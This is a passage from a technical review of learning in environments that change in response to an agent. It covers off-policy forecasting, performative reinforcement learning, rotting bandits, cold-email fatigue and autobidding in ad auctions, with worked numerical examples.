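The third step needs care because the predictor is itself a noisy estimate. Ordinary least squares allows for noise in the quantity it predicts, but independent noise in the predictor shrinks the fitted slope towards zero. If the noise has the same mean square as the true values, a line fitted through the origin has half the correct slope, and a policy's returns would appear to halve every episode even if they were constant.

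OPEN corrects for noise in the predictor with an instrumental variable, a quantity that is correlated with the predictor but not with its noise. The instrument is the estimate from one episode earlier. OPEN first predicts the estimate for episode i from the one for episode i − 1, which smooths out the noise, and then regresses the corrected estimate for episode i + 1 on that prediction. Chandak and colleagues prove that if both relationships are linear, the fitted slope converges to the true one as the log grows.

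If the robot plans to keep running on 80% of days, every importance ratio is 1 and OPEN extrapolates the robot's own returns. Whether the motors wear from use or from rust matters only if the robot might change its policy.

### How well the method works

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in four simulations, with 30 trials for each rate of change. The first was the robot. In the second, a car climbing a hill lost engine force in proportion to how fast it had been driven. The third simulated a patient with type 1 diabetes whose physiology swung between two known settings, a purely passive change. The fourth involved dispatching air ambulances in a conflict zone. Its change was hybrid because the rate of urgent calls rose and fell on its own, while heavily used ambulances became slower.

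Chandak and colleagues compared OPEN with an estimator that ignores change and one that allows only for passive change. The first became more biased as the environment changed faster. The second followed the trend better but did worse than OPEN, even in the diabetes simulator, where its assumption was true. They attribute the diabetes result to the second estimator's sensitivity to its settings. In the robot simulation, the logged policy mostly made the robot walk, and OPEN correctly predicted that returns would fall faster under a policy that made it run more often.

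The experimenters wrote the rules of change in all these simulations, so the results show what OPEN can do when such a rule exists. OPEN's errors grew when the environment changed quickly, partly because importance ratios multiply over the steps of an episode and can become very large. OPEN gives no confidence intervals, and Chandak and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to use it in its current form where safety is at stake.

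The assumption fails when past returns give no sign of future changes. For example, an industrial motor may degrade for months without affecting output and then break. The problem is easier to fix when returns rise and fall in a cycle. The latest return alone doesn't show which way they are heading, but the last two do, and OPEN can use several past episodes.

OPEN also requires that the logged policy sometimes took the actions the new policy would take. A robot that has run every day has no record of walking, so OPEN cannot help it, even though this kind of learner needs OPEN most.

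### Would a larger state solve the problem?

One objection to this approach is that the environment only seems to change because its description leaves something out. If the state includes the condition of the motors, the rules are fixed. Let w be that condition, starting at 1. Walking always earns 8w a day, while running always earns 10w and multiplies w by 0.98. Ordinary planning methods can then find the best policy. For a robot that will be scrapped after 100 days, the best policy is to walk for 88 days and run for the last 12, when too little time is left for the wear to outweigh the extra reward. This earns about 812, compared with 800 for walking throughout.

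The objection is correct as a description, and an agent that can measure the missing quantity should do so. Expanding the state can always make the environment stationary, because adding the time t is enough. Khetarpal and colleagues also see a theoretical benefit, because the larger system has well-defined long-run behaviour.

But a larger state helps learning only if the agent can observe or infer it. A recommender system does not observe its users' changing tastes, and Chandak and colleagues point out that past observations often do not reveal a hidden variable, even in a fixed environment.

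The agent also has to learn what happens in each state, usually by visiting it many times, but a state that includes the time never occurs twice. Behdin and colleagues base their account of deployed agents on this fact. In their account, an agent's whole history determines what comes next, and no history recurs. Methods for learning from one long run generally assume that the agent can get back to every state. That assumption is false when motors wear out, or when a health service would have to return to an earlier decade to try different treatments.

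An agent in this position needs an assumption that connects states it has seen with states it has not, and enlarging the state does not supply one. In the calculation above, the assumption was that returns are proportional to w. For OPEN, it is that the rule of change is fixed.

### Policies that are stable in the environment they produce

OPEN evaluates policies but does not find them. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies what happens when an agent repeatedly looks for the best policy and its environment changes in response each time. Deploying policy π produces an environment M(π) with its own transition rule P_π and rewards r_π. V(π′; π) is the expected return of policy π′ in M(π).

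- A policy π is performatively stable if no other policy earns more in its environment, so that V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π) for every π′.
- It is performatively optimal if V(π; π) is as high as possible, with each policy judged in its own environment.

This framework assumes that the environment depends only on the current policy and changes as soon as the policy does. The robot's motors don't fit, since their condition depends on every past day. Other researchers have since extended it to environments that adjust gradually.

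The best policy and the stable policy can differ even with a single state. Suppose a policy picks action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. Action a earns 1/2 − εθ and b earns 1/2 + εθ, so each earns less the more often the policy picks it. With ε = 0.2, the best choice is θ = 0.25, which earns 0.525 on average. At that θ, b earns 0.55 and a earns 0.45, so an agent that retrains switches entirely to b. Both actions then earn 0.5, so the agent has no reason to switch back, and always picking b is the stable policy.

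For larger problems, Mandal and colleagues work with the occupancy measure d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The agent's return is the sum of d(s, a)r(s, a) over all states and actions. They subtract a penalty of (λ/2)Σd(s, a)² from this return, which encourages the agent to spread its visits evenly, so its policy changes less abruptly when the environment changes. Each round of retraining finds the occupancy measure with the highest penalised return in the current environment, and the environment then changes in response.

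As in supervised learning, convergence requires limits on sensitivity. When d changes by one unit, the rewards may change by at most ε_r and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p. Retraining then converges to a stable policy for the penalised objective if

λ > 12S^{3/2}(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states.

This condition is very demanding. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.001, λ must exceed about 197,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in total. With two actions per state, the penalty would be at least 490,000, so the agent would practically ignore its rewards.

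Retraining can converge under much milder conditions than the theorem requires. Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a small grid world where the learner steered towards a goal and other agents could overrule its moves. With a penalty weight of 1, retraining converged if the other agents responded smoothly to the learner's policy, but never converged if their responses were nearly all-or-nothing. Even with smoother responses, it failed to converge when the penalty was too weak.

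The original method handles each state separately, which is impractical when there are very many states. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanovic, 2024) extends the convergence result to environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features.

### Why changing transitions are harder than changing rewards

When only the rewards respond to the policy, the agent can still follow the same trajectories through the environment, and it can calculate each one's new return by adding up the new rewards. When the transitions respond, some trajectories become impossible and others become possible.

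In Mandal and colleagues' formulation, the transition rule determines which occupancy measures are possible. If the rule changes, so does the set the agent chooses from, and the convergence proof for supervised learning no longer applies. They had to work with the dual problem, an equivalent formulation in which the set of candidates does not change. The difficulty also appears in their condition on λ, which, with ten states, weights the sensitivity of the transitions 25 times as heavily as that of the rewards.

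Changes in transitions are also harder to learn about. A supervised learner can draw independent examples from the new distribution and test any model on them, but an agent observes the new environment only along the paths its current policy takes. To evaluate another policy, it needs to know what happens in states it may rarely reach.

### Local and global stability

Farina and Perdomo showed that in supervised learning, a developer who randomises over models can reach stability however abruptly people respond. Debmalya Mandal tried to extend this result to policies in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) and found that only a weaker kind of stability carries over.

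A mixture of policies is globally stable if no single policy would have earned more, on average, in the environments that the mixture's policies produce. It is locally stable if choosing different actions in the states its policies visit, and otherwise acting as before, would bring no gain on average. This average weights each state by how often the policies visit it. For a single policy, local stability means that no small change would raise its return in its current environment.

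Mandal proves that a simple algorithm reaches local stability however the environment responds. After each deployment, the algorithm raises the probability of the actions that did well in each state, with more weight on states the agent visits often. An equal mixture of all the deployed policies gets ten times closer to local stability after a hundred times as many deployments.

Sometimes no mixture is globally stable. Suppose an agent must survive ten stages to earn any reward, and at each stage it picks action 1 or action 2. In environment A, action 1 is always safe and action 2 is fatal 20% of the time. In environment B, the two are reversed. Each policy produces the environment in which an agent following it is less likely to survive.

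A mixture could contain two policies that both choose almost at random, one slightly preferring action 1 and the other action 2. The first produces environment B and the second produces environment A. Either policy survives a stage about 90% of the time, and all ten stages about 35% of the time. Action 1 is 100% safe in A and 80% safe in B, so switching to it at a single stage still gives an average survival rate of 90% for that stage. The mixture is therefore almost exactly locally stable. But a policy that chose action 1 at every stage would always survive in A and would survive 11% of the time in B, an average of about 55%.

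Changing all ten stages together has a large effect, even though changing just one has no effect on average. If there were only one stage, local and global stability would be the same. For the ten-stage example, Mandal proves that every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a sixteenth of the value of guaranteed survival.

A mixture can still get near global stability if the transitions stay within a narrow range. Suppose that, for every policy, the probabilities of the next state differ from some fixed reference by at most ε_P in total. The rewards may respond in any way at all. A similar algorithm then brings the gap down to a floor of

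γε_P/(1 − γ)³

The theorem gives no guarantee below this floor, however long the algorithm runs. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, the floor is 9 and the highest possible return is 10, so the guarantee is nearly meaningless unless the transitions barely change.

The true limit may be much lower. In a two-stage version of the survival example, no mixture can avoid a gap of order ε_P². Mandal also proves a lower bound of γε_P/(8(1 − γ)), about 0.011 for the same figures, but the proof covers only learners that have seen a limited number of trajectories, up to about 8,300 with 20 actions.

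### Searching for the optimal policy

A stable policy may get much less reward than the optimal one. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the first algorithm proven to approach the optimal policy with the number of steps growing only polynomially with the required accuracy.

Chen and Huang's algorithm tests each policy in the environment that policy produces, whereas repeated retraining compares policies within one environment. The algorithm makes a small random change to the current policy, deploys one policy with that change and another with the opposite change, and measures the return of each after the environment has responded. From many such pairs, it estimates the direction in which the return rises and moves the policy slightly in that direction.

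In the single-state example, an agent at θ = 0.1 might try 0.05 and 0.15. These give average rewards of 0.509 and 0.521, so the agent raises θ. At θ = 0.25, trying 0.2 and 0.3 gives the same average reward, 0.524, so the agent stays at 0.25. This is the optimum, and retraining would move the agent away from it.

The guarantee requires that rewards and transitions respond smoothly to the policy and that every policy visits every state often enough. The objective must also include a bonus for randomness that is large relative to how strongly the environment responds to the policy, so the resulting policy is optimal for the objective with the bonus included. If the bonus is too small, the algorithm still finds a policy that no small change improves, but that policy may not be the best one.

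The number of policy evaluations grows roughly as 1/τ⁴, where τ is the permitted shortfall, so halving the shortfall takes about 16 times as many. Each evaluation requires deploying a new policy and letting the environment respond. This is practical in a simulator, where Chen and Huang found that their algorithm did better than retraining, but few firms could change a live policy thousands of times. The method also assumes that the environment depends only on the current policy. This assumption fails for a robot that wears down its motors by trying a policy of running more, because the wear remains when it changes policy again.

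### Other agents that learn

Other agents are a common source of hybrid non-stationarity. A learner that doesn't model them treats them as part of the environment, so the environment's transition rule is an average over what they might do. Suppose a delivery robot always gets across a junction if a pedestrian gives way, and gets across 20% of the time otherwise. If pedestrians give way 90% of the time, the robot crosses with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. If they give way only half the time, the probability falls to 0.60. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) models change this way, with fixed physical rules and a parameter for the other agent's behaviour.

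Pedestrians may have stopped giving way because they learned that the robot always brakes, which is an active change. They may also be hurrying more because it is winter, which is a passive change. An agent whose rivals are also learning, as is common among pricing algorithms, faces both kinds of change at once, because the rivals adapt to it, to one another and to outside events.

One response is to treat the other agents' policies and learning rules as a hidden part of the state. Khetarpal and colleagues describe one such framework, the active Markov game, in which an agent can account for how its actions will affect what others learn. This again enlarges the state and has the same weakness, because the agent does not observe those rules and cannot reset the other agents to how they were before.

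When an agent has rivals, a mixture of policies can be locally stable without being globally stable, even if the rules of the game never change. In Mandal's version of the survival example, a second player decides which action is safe, instead of the environment. A mixture of the two players' policies can then be perfectly locally stable even though the first player could do much better by committing to one action throughout.

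Whether a new policy is an improvement can depend on how long others have to adapt to it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, studied agents that propose changes to their own policies and adopt those that score well on a quick test. In Leduc poker, a simplified card game, 2.5% of the changes that had looked like improvements left the agent worse off when opponents adapted for one step, compared with 51.7% when opponents adapted for eight.

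Wang and colleagues also looked at 90 decisions in two poker games and a suite of other multi-agent games. In 51 of them, none of the options that the less realistic test ranked highest was among the best after deployment. Greater average accuracy would not necessarily fix this. They prove that a test can rank a whole range of policies almost perfectly and still be wrong about every change an agent proposes, if it ranks two neighbouring policies in the wrong order and the agent keeps proposing to move from the better to the worse. They recommend using the limited number of realistic trials for comparisons that could alter the decision. In simulated driving, where other cars reacted to each candidate policy, the average loss from choosing the wrong update was 0.0055 with this approach, compared with 0.0435 when the same number of trials was spread evenly.

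## Using up a lead list or an audience

An agent can deplete its environment even if nobody in it is adapting strategically. For example, the reply rate of the sales agent described earlier falls as it works through a list of prospects, and there are several possible reasons. The agent may have written to the most promising people first and now be reaching the rest. It may be writing to the same people again, and they are tired of it. Recipients may have reported its messages as spam, so mail providers now deliver fewer of them to inboxes. Or the market may have changed, perhaps because a competitor launched a cheaper product. Only the market change would have happened regardless of what the agent did.

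The remedies differ too. A pause may win back tired prospects, but it does nothing for a list that has only weak prospects left.

### A list of 1,000 prospects

Suppose 200 people on the list each have a 10% chance of replying to a first message, 300 have a 5% chance and 500 have a 2% chance. The agent writes to 100 a day, starting with those most likely to reply. On average it gets 10 replies a day for two days, 5 a day for the next three and 2 a day for the last five. The reply rate falls from 10% to 2%, although no prospect has become less likely to reply.

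In random order, the reply rate would average 4.5% every day. Both orders produce 45 replies in total, so if the agent is going to write to everyone once, the decline does not mean fewer replies.

An agent that misreads this decline can make bad forecasts and reject better messages. After 500 messages the agent has 35 replies, a rate of 7%. If it expects the same rate from the other 500 people, it will forecast 35 more replies and get 10. It might also blame the decline on its wording and write a new message. Even if the new wording raised everyone's chance of replying by half, only 3% of the remaining prospects would reply, and the agent would wrongly conclude that the old wording was better.

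### Adding fatigue

Now suppose a second message is half as likely to get a reply as the first. In week 1 the agent writes to the best 200 people, and 20 reply. In week 2 it writes to the next 300 people and again to the 180 who didn't answer. It gets 15 replies from the new people and 9 from the others, which is 5% of each group. The rates match because the people who got a second message were twice as responsive to begin with, but the agent would conclude that second messages work as well as first ones.

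Contacting people in a random order removes this confusion. The agent shuffles the list and writes to 500 people in week 1. In week 2 it writes to the other 500, and again to everyone in the first 500 who didn't reply.

| Messages | Best-first order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| First messages, week 1 | 10% of 200 | 4.5% of 500 |
| First messages, week 2 | 5% of 300 | 4.5% of 500 |
| Second messages, week 2 | 5% of 180 | 2.2% of about 478 |

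The two random halves contain similar people, so the gap between 4.5% and 2.2% in week 2 is almost entirely fatigue. (Without fatigue, second messages would have got 4.4%, because the keenest prospects are a little more likely to have replied already.)

The same design can reveal changes that affect everyone. If the rate for first messages had fallen from 4.5% in week 1 to 3% in week 2, neither the order nor fatigue would explain it, because the second half had never heard from the agent. The remaining explanations would be the market and the mail providers. Comparing providers could help separate the two, since a fall in demand should not be confined to Gmail addresses.

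One list of this size is barely enough to detect the fatigue. The expected gap of 2.3 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.1, so a conventional test at the 5% level would miss it about half the time. The random order also delays some replies, so the first 500 messages get about 22 replies instead of 35.

### Evidence on repeated contact

The halving in this example is an assumption, and one large experiment points the other way. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, two of its marketing professors, Navdeep Sahni and Sridhar Narayanan, tested retargeted ads, which a seller shows to people who have already visited its website. They studied more than 230,000 visitors to BuildDirect.com, a Canadian seller of home-improvement products. For four weeks they varied the maximum number of ads each visitor could see, and some visitors saw none.

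Switching the ads on brought 14.6% more users back to the site within four weeks. Ads in the second week also had a larger effect on users who had been shown ads in the first week. If each exposure weakened the next, the effect on those users would have been smaller.

The visitors had all recently come to the site on their own initiative, and returning to a site takes less effort than answering a stranger's email. The result is therefore weak evidence about cold email, but it is a good reason to test for fatigue rather than assume it.

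*Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) cites a 2009 finding by Agarwal and colleagues that click rates on articles fell as the articles were shown more. Readers may have grown tired of the articles, or those who wanted to click may have done so early.

### How mail providers react

Mail providers publish some of their rules for senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines* limit the spam rate, which is based on how often recipients report a sender's messages as spam. Senders to personal Gmail accounts should keep it below 0.10% and never let it reach 0.30%. If an agent sends 200 messages in a day, a single complaint would put it over the upper limit.

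A high spam rate makes Gmail more likely to classify later messages as spam, and lowering the rate can take time to help. Google also warns that suddenly doubling the volume of email could lead to rate limits or hurt the sender's reputation. It asks senders not to buy addresses or write to people who haven't signed up, which would rule out much of what a sales agent does.

Some consequences continue after the behaviour that caused them has stopped. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a domain that sends close to 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts in 24 hours, even once, is permanently classified as a bulk sender. A bulk sender whose spam rate goes above 0.3% cannot get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row. The rules don't cover mail to Google Workspace, the company's service for organisations, so they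 may be a poor guide for an agent that writes mostly to businesses.

Yahoo declines to give a volume threshold in its *FAQs* for senders, but warns that a sudden spike can make a sender look compromised and get its mail sent to spam. Under Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, a domain that sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com must pass three checks that prove who sent the messages, or they go to the junk folder. An agent that grew past this limit without setting up the checks would get fewer replies even if recipients were just as interested.

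None of these providers says what share of messages goes to spam at a given complaint rate, so an agent has to estimate the damage itself. Other senders may have caused that damage, because many senders share an IP address and Google warns that one sender's behavior affects the reputation of everyone on it.

### Rotting bandits

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of K options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Levine and colleagues introduced the name "rotting bandits" for the case where options lose value with use. Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, also allow options to lose value with time. They write the expected reward of option i as

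μᵢ(t, n)

where t is the time and n is the number of times the learner has already chosen that option. The reward can fall as t or n increases, but it never rises.

Decay is rested if the reward depends only on n, the number of times the learner has chosen the option. The option then keeps its value until the learner chooses it again, which makes rested decay a kind of active non-stationarity. Decay is restless, and the non-stationarity passive, if the reward depends only on the time t, so that the option declines whether or not the learner chooses it.

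Suppose the sales agent's options are groups of prospects, such as dentists and law firms. Fatigue among dentists and the decline from writing to the keenest dentists first are both rested decay. Seznec and colleagues illustrate restless decay with clicks on news articles on Yahoo's front page in May 2009. The chance of a click drifted down between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. Eastern time, apparently because Americans read less news at night. The articles were a random selection, so showing the best ones first could not have caused the decline.

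A learner that knew every μ could choose optimally in both cases by always taking the option with the highest current reward. Under restless decay, this works because the learner's choices don't affect later rewards. Under rested decay, the total reward depends only on how often the learner chooses each option, and since each option's rewards only fall, always taking the highest one collects the highest rewards available. Writing to the best prospects first is an example of this greedy rule.

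Regret in this setting is the reward lost compared with the best possible sequence of choices. This is a harder standard than the best single choice, which was the benchmark for online algorithms in performative prediction.

A learner that has to estimate the rewards can't rely on lifetime averages. In one of Levine and colleagues' simulations, one option always paid 0.5 on average, while the other paid 1 for its first 7,500 choices and 0.4 after that. The second option's lifetime average would have taken another 37,500 choices after the drop to fall to 0.5, so a learner that compared lifetime averages would not have switched within the simulation's 30,000 rounds. Their algorithm averages only recent rewards, and it beat three standard algorithms in every run.

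### RAW-UCB

The right amount of history to use depends on how fast an option decays, which the learner doesn't know. Seznec and colleagues' algorithm, RAW-UCB (Rotting Adaptive Window Upper Confidence Bound), tries every possible window. If the learner has chosen option i Nᵢ times before, the option's index is

indexᵢ = min over h ≤ Nᵢ of [average of its last h rewards + σ√(2α ln t / h)]

and the learner chooses the option with the highest index. Here σ is the size of the noise in the rewards, and α sets how cautious the algorithm is.

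The square-root term is a margin for chance, which shrinks as the window gets longer. Because rewards never rise, an option's true average over any recent window is at least as high as its next reward. Each window's observed average plus its margin is therefore very likely an upper limit on the next reward, and the algorithm can use the lowest of these limits.

For example, take t = 1,000, σ = 0.5 and α = 1.4, a value that worked well in Seznec and colleagues' experiments. An option has averaged 0.50 over its 400 choices but only 0.30 over the last 100. The margins are 0.11 and 0.22, so the limits are 0.61 and 0.52. The shorter window gives the lower limit, so the old rewards no longer make the option look better than it is.

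If all decay is rested, RAW-UCB's regret grows roughly as √(KT) over T rounds, so 100 times as many rounds produce about 10 times as much regret. Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2019), in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*, had already achieved this rate with a more complicated algorithm. Even when rewards don't change, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. If all decay is restless, the regret grows roughly as (VKT²)^{1/3}, where V is an upper bound on the total decline. This rate is also the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors.

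RAW-UCB achieves both rates with no information about which kind of decay is present. An agent can therefore do nearly as well as possible without finding out whether it caused the decline, as long as all its options have the same kind of decay.

These guarantees apply to long runs. With the settings above, the margin after 400 messages to one group is 11 percentage points, more than the gap between the best and worst prospects on the list of 1,000.

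### When one option won't wait

Seznec and colleagues also prove that no learner can do well in every case when one option is rested and the other is restless. Their proof uses two situations that the learner cannot tell apart until it can no longer make up for a wrong choice.

Suppose a sales agent has 100 days and spends each day on either its own list or people registered for a trade fair. The registrants earn it 1/2 a day until the fair ends on day 50, and nothing after that. Its own list earns 1 a day and declines only with use. A shallow list earns nothing after 50 days of use, while a deep one lasts all 100 days.

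With a shallow list, the best plan is to spend 50 days on the registrants and then 50 on the list, which earns 25 + 50 = 75. With a deep list, the best plan is to use the list throughout and earn 100. The greedy rule always starts with the list, so it earns only 50 if the list is shallow. Its regret is then 25, or T/4.

During the first 50 days, the agent gets the same rewards whether the list is shallow or deep. Suppose it spends n of those days on the registrants.

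- If the list is deep, the agent loses at least n/2.
- If the list is shallow, it can earn at most 50 + n/2, so it loses at least 25 − n/2.

These two losses add up to 25, so at least one of them is 12.5 (T/8) or more. The regret grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per day doesn't shrink when the agent has more time.

If the registrants stayed available, there would be no conflict, because the agent could use up its list first and then turn to them.

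A better analysis of past data would not help. The rewards in this example have no noise, and the agent may know that the list declines only with use and that the fair ends on day 50. But it doesn't know how deep the list is, and it can find out only by using the list up. To choose well, the agent therefore needs some idea of how each option will decline in future, as well as what causes each decline.

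A sales agent can sometimes count the names it has left. Levine and colleagues also study rested options whose decline follows one of a known set of curves. If the learner can identify the curve from early results, it can plan for the rest of the decline, and in one version of the problem its total regret eventually approaches zero. In the trade fair example, the agent cannot distinguish the two possibilities from early results.

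### Options that wear each other out

When dentists report an agent's messages as spam, mail providers may also put its later messages to law firms in the spam folder. The providers' reactions are therefore neither purely rested nor purely restless.

*Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (Genalti, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) represents such effects as links between options. Choosing an option ages it and every option linked to it. With no links, each option ages only when chosen, so all decay is rested. If every option is linked to every other, each choice ages all of them by one step, as the passage of time would, and the decay is restless.

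Suppose an agent sends mail from two domains with separate reputations, and each message ages every option on its domain. The options then form two groups, with every pair linked inside each group. Genalti and colleagues prove that RAW-UCB's regret grows more slowly than T in such cases, even if the learner doesn't know the groups.

If the options don't fall into separate groups like these, there are cases where every learner has a regret of at least T/12, again without noise. For example, an agent might be able to send a newsletter to everyone, a message to dentists only or a message to law firms only. The newsletter is linked to both of the other mailings, but they are not linked to each other.

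Over 100 rounds, each separate mailing earns 2/3 until it has aged 50 times, and then nothing. The newsletter earns 1, and it either stops earning after it has aged 50 times or never stops. The best plan is to use only the separate mailings if the newsletter stops, for a total of about 67, and to send only the newsletter if it never stops, for a total of 100. As with the trade fair, the agent can't tell which case it is in during the first half.

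### A list too long to finish

Some lists contain more prospects than an agent can contact. *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits* (Kim, Vojnović and Yun, 2022) studies rested decay with an endless supply of options. The options' starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an option loses at most ρ each time the learner chooses it. Regret is the shortfall from earning 1 in every round.

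The learner has to keep trying new options because good ones wear out. Suppose it accepts any option within δ of the best. It has to try about 1/δ options to find one, and most of the failures give substantially less reward than the best. The option it finds lasts for about δ/ρ choices before its reward drops by another δ. The learner therefore loses about ρ/δ² of reward per round by searching, and about δ by accepting less than the best. The total loss is lowest when δ is about ρ^{1/3}.

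Kim and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret is at least of order ρ^{1/3}T, unless ρ is so small that the decay hardly matters. Ignoring constants, ρ = 0.001 means the learner loses about a tenth of the maximum reward per round. Rested decay made learning no harder when the number of options was fixed. It makes learning harder here because the benchmark stays at 1 while every option the learner has found gets worse.

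### Rewards that recover after rest

Fatigue often wears off. *NeurWIN* (2021), which trains neural networks to schedule options that change over time, uses the reward

f(z) = θ₀(1 − e^{−θ₁z})

where z is the time since the learner last chose the option. The reward climbs towards θ₀, and θ₁ sets how fast.

The greedy rule is no longer always best. Suppose one audience has θ₀ = 10 and θ₁ = 0.5 per week, so writing to it earns 3.9 after one week's rest, 6.3 after two and 8.6 after four. Writing to a second audience always earns 6, and the agent can write to only one audience each week. The greedy rule returns to the first audience every two weeks, as soon as doing so would earn more than 6, and averages 6.16 a week. Returning every four weeks instead would raise the average to 6.66.

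RAW-UCB's index also stops being reliable, because it depends on rewards never rising. An audience that responded poorly while tired would keep a low index after recovering, and the agent might not write to it again for a long time. Seznec and colleagues point out that when rewards can rise, past results don't limit what an option's reward could be now. Algorithms for that case have to discount old results, watch for changes or return to options that look poor. For a sales agent, returning means writing to people who seem to have lost interest, and each message risks another spam complaint.

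## Bidding in ad auctions

In an ad auction, unlike when it writes to a list of prospects, the agent competes with other bidders who have their own budgets and software. Its bids affect both what they pay and how they bid next.

### Prices, budgets and autobidders

When someone opens a page or an app, the platform auctions an impression, which is the chance to show that person an ad. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid in a first-price auction, or the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Platforms that sell several ad positions at once often use a generalised version of the second-price rule.

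Most large platforms offer advertisers an autobidder, software that places the bids for them. The advertiser sets a budget and often a target, such as a maximum average cost per sale. *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (Yang, Zuo and Kim, 2026) describes the usual design. A model estimates the value v of each impression, and the autobidder bids αv, where α is called the pacing multiplier. The autobidder lowers α if it is spending too fast and raises α if money would be left over. On real platforms it might adjust α every 30 minutes, according to *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

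A bidder can change the data it sees later. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest bid below its own, so even a losing bid can set the price. The losing bidder therefore influences how quickly a rival's budget runs out and how many of the remaining auctions that rival can enter. Even before the budget runs out, higher prices may push the rival over its target cost. Its autobidder will then lower α, and the agent will face lower bids in the next half hour.

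The agent's bids also determine which results it sees. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) points out that in real-time bidding, a training example exists only if the bid won. Suppose the winner pays the highest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $2. An agent that bids $1.00 pays $0.50 on average when it wins, while one that bids $1.60 pays $0.80. Raising the bid from $1.00 to $1.60 would therefore raise the agent's average price by 60%, even though no rival had changed anything.

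### Draining a rival's budget

Suppose an agent and one rival compete in 100 second-price auctions a day, and the platform accepts no bid below $0.50. The rival has a budget of $90 and bids $2 until the money runs out. The agent bids less than $2, so it loses every auction that the rival can afford.

| Agent's bid | Auctions the rival wins | Rival's spending | Auctions the agent wins | Agent's spending |
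|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | 100 | $60 | 0 | $0 |
| $1.00 | 90 | $90 | 10 | $5 |
| $1.80 | 50 | $90 | 50 | $25 |

If the agent bids $1.80, its log shows 50 losses in the morning and 50 wins at $0.50 in the afternoon. This looks like a market in which demand falls after lunch. An agent that believed this would skip the morning and bid perhaps $0.60 in the afternoon. The rival would then win all 100 impressions, paying $0.50 for each one in the morning and $0.60 for each one in the afternoon, and have $35 left.

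How much of the price fall the agent caused depends on what its bid is compared with. If it had not bid, the rival would have spent only $50 and kept bidding all day, so the whole fall is self-caused. If it had bid $1.00, the last ten auctions would still have been cheap, so the higher bid lowered the price in only the other 40 cheap auctions.

The cheap afternoons may also disappear once the rival adjusts. Its autobidder might lower the bid to $1.50 because the budget is gone by noon. The agent's $1.80 bid would then win every auction, at $1.50 each. If an impression is worth only $1.00 to the agent, that bid would lose $50 a day, although it cost nothing while the rival was outbidding it.

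In a first-price auction, the rival would pay its own bid of $2 no matter what the agent bid, and its budget would last for 45 auctions. The agent could drain that budget faster only by provoking the rival to bid more.

### Why logged auctions hide the effect

Learning by live bidding costs money, so developers usually train and test bidding methods on logs of past auctions. The simplest test replays each auction with the rivals' recorded bids, and the agent wins if its bid is the highest.

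Replaying the log from the day the agent bid $1.80 gives the wrong result for a policy of bidding $0.60 in the afternoon only. The rival made no bids that afternoon, so the replay gives the agent 50 wins for $25, as before. In the live market, the same policy wins nothing. The replay also makes the morning bids look useless because they all lost, even though they made the afternoon cheap.

Much recent research uses AuctionNet, a simulated market released by Alibaba in which 48 autobidders compete. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), which tests small language models as bidders, scores a bid b on AuctionNet data as

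p(b)(v − b)

where p(b) is the share of recorded opportunities with a competing price of at most b. A higher bid wins more often in this formula, but it never changes the competing prices.

Logs can still be very useful. In *Bid2X*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on bidding records from the shopping platform Taobao to predict the cost and results of a given bid. In live tests, it raised the value of goods sold by 4.65%. A model of this kind can learn how rivals usually reacted to the bids in its records, but those records provide little evidence about how rivals would react to bidding patterns that nobody has tried. Yang, Zuo and Kim accept a similar limit. Their model predicts how cost and value depend on α, but they say they aim for good predictions in deployment, not the true causal effect of each α.

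### Fixed rivals and responding rivals

AuctionNet's standard test replaces one advertiser at a time and replays the bids of the others. *AIGB-R1* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for many methods under this test. Yang, Lyu and colleagues instead let all 48 advertisers bid live, using the same method for each. In both cases, the score is the number of conversions, such as sales, with a penalty if the cost per conversion exceeds the advertiser's target.

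| Method | Score with replayed rivals | Score with all 48 bidding live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVE | 376 | 242 | −36% |
| GAS | 359 | 314 | −12% |
| Decision Transformer | 329 | 288 | −13% |
| CBD | 298 | 189 | −36% |
| IQL | 281 | 290 | +3% |
| BCQ | 270 | 170 | −37% |

IQL and BCQ are reinforcement learning methods that learn from logs. The other four generate bids the way a language model generates text or an image model generates pictures. GAVE had the highest score of the six against replayed bids but only the fourth highest when all the bidders bid live. In the live test it spent its whole budget and won many conversions, but it paid an average of 14% more per conversion than the target, and the penalty for this cut its score from 335 to 242.

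These differences don't measure the effect of one agent's own bids, mainly because all 48 advertisers changed their method at once, which only the platform could arrange. Two research teams also trained and tuned the methods separately, and the live market had a price floor, set at 80% of the lowest winning price in the original data, in case bidders all drifted towards low bids.

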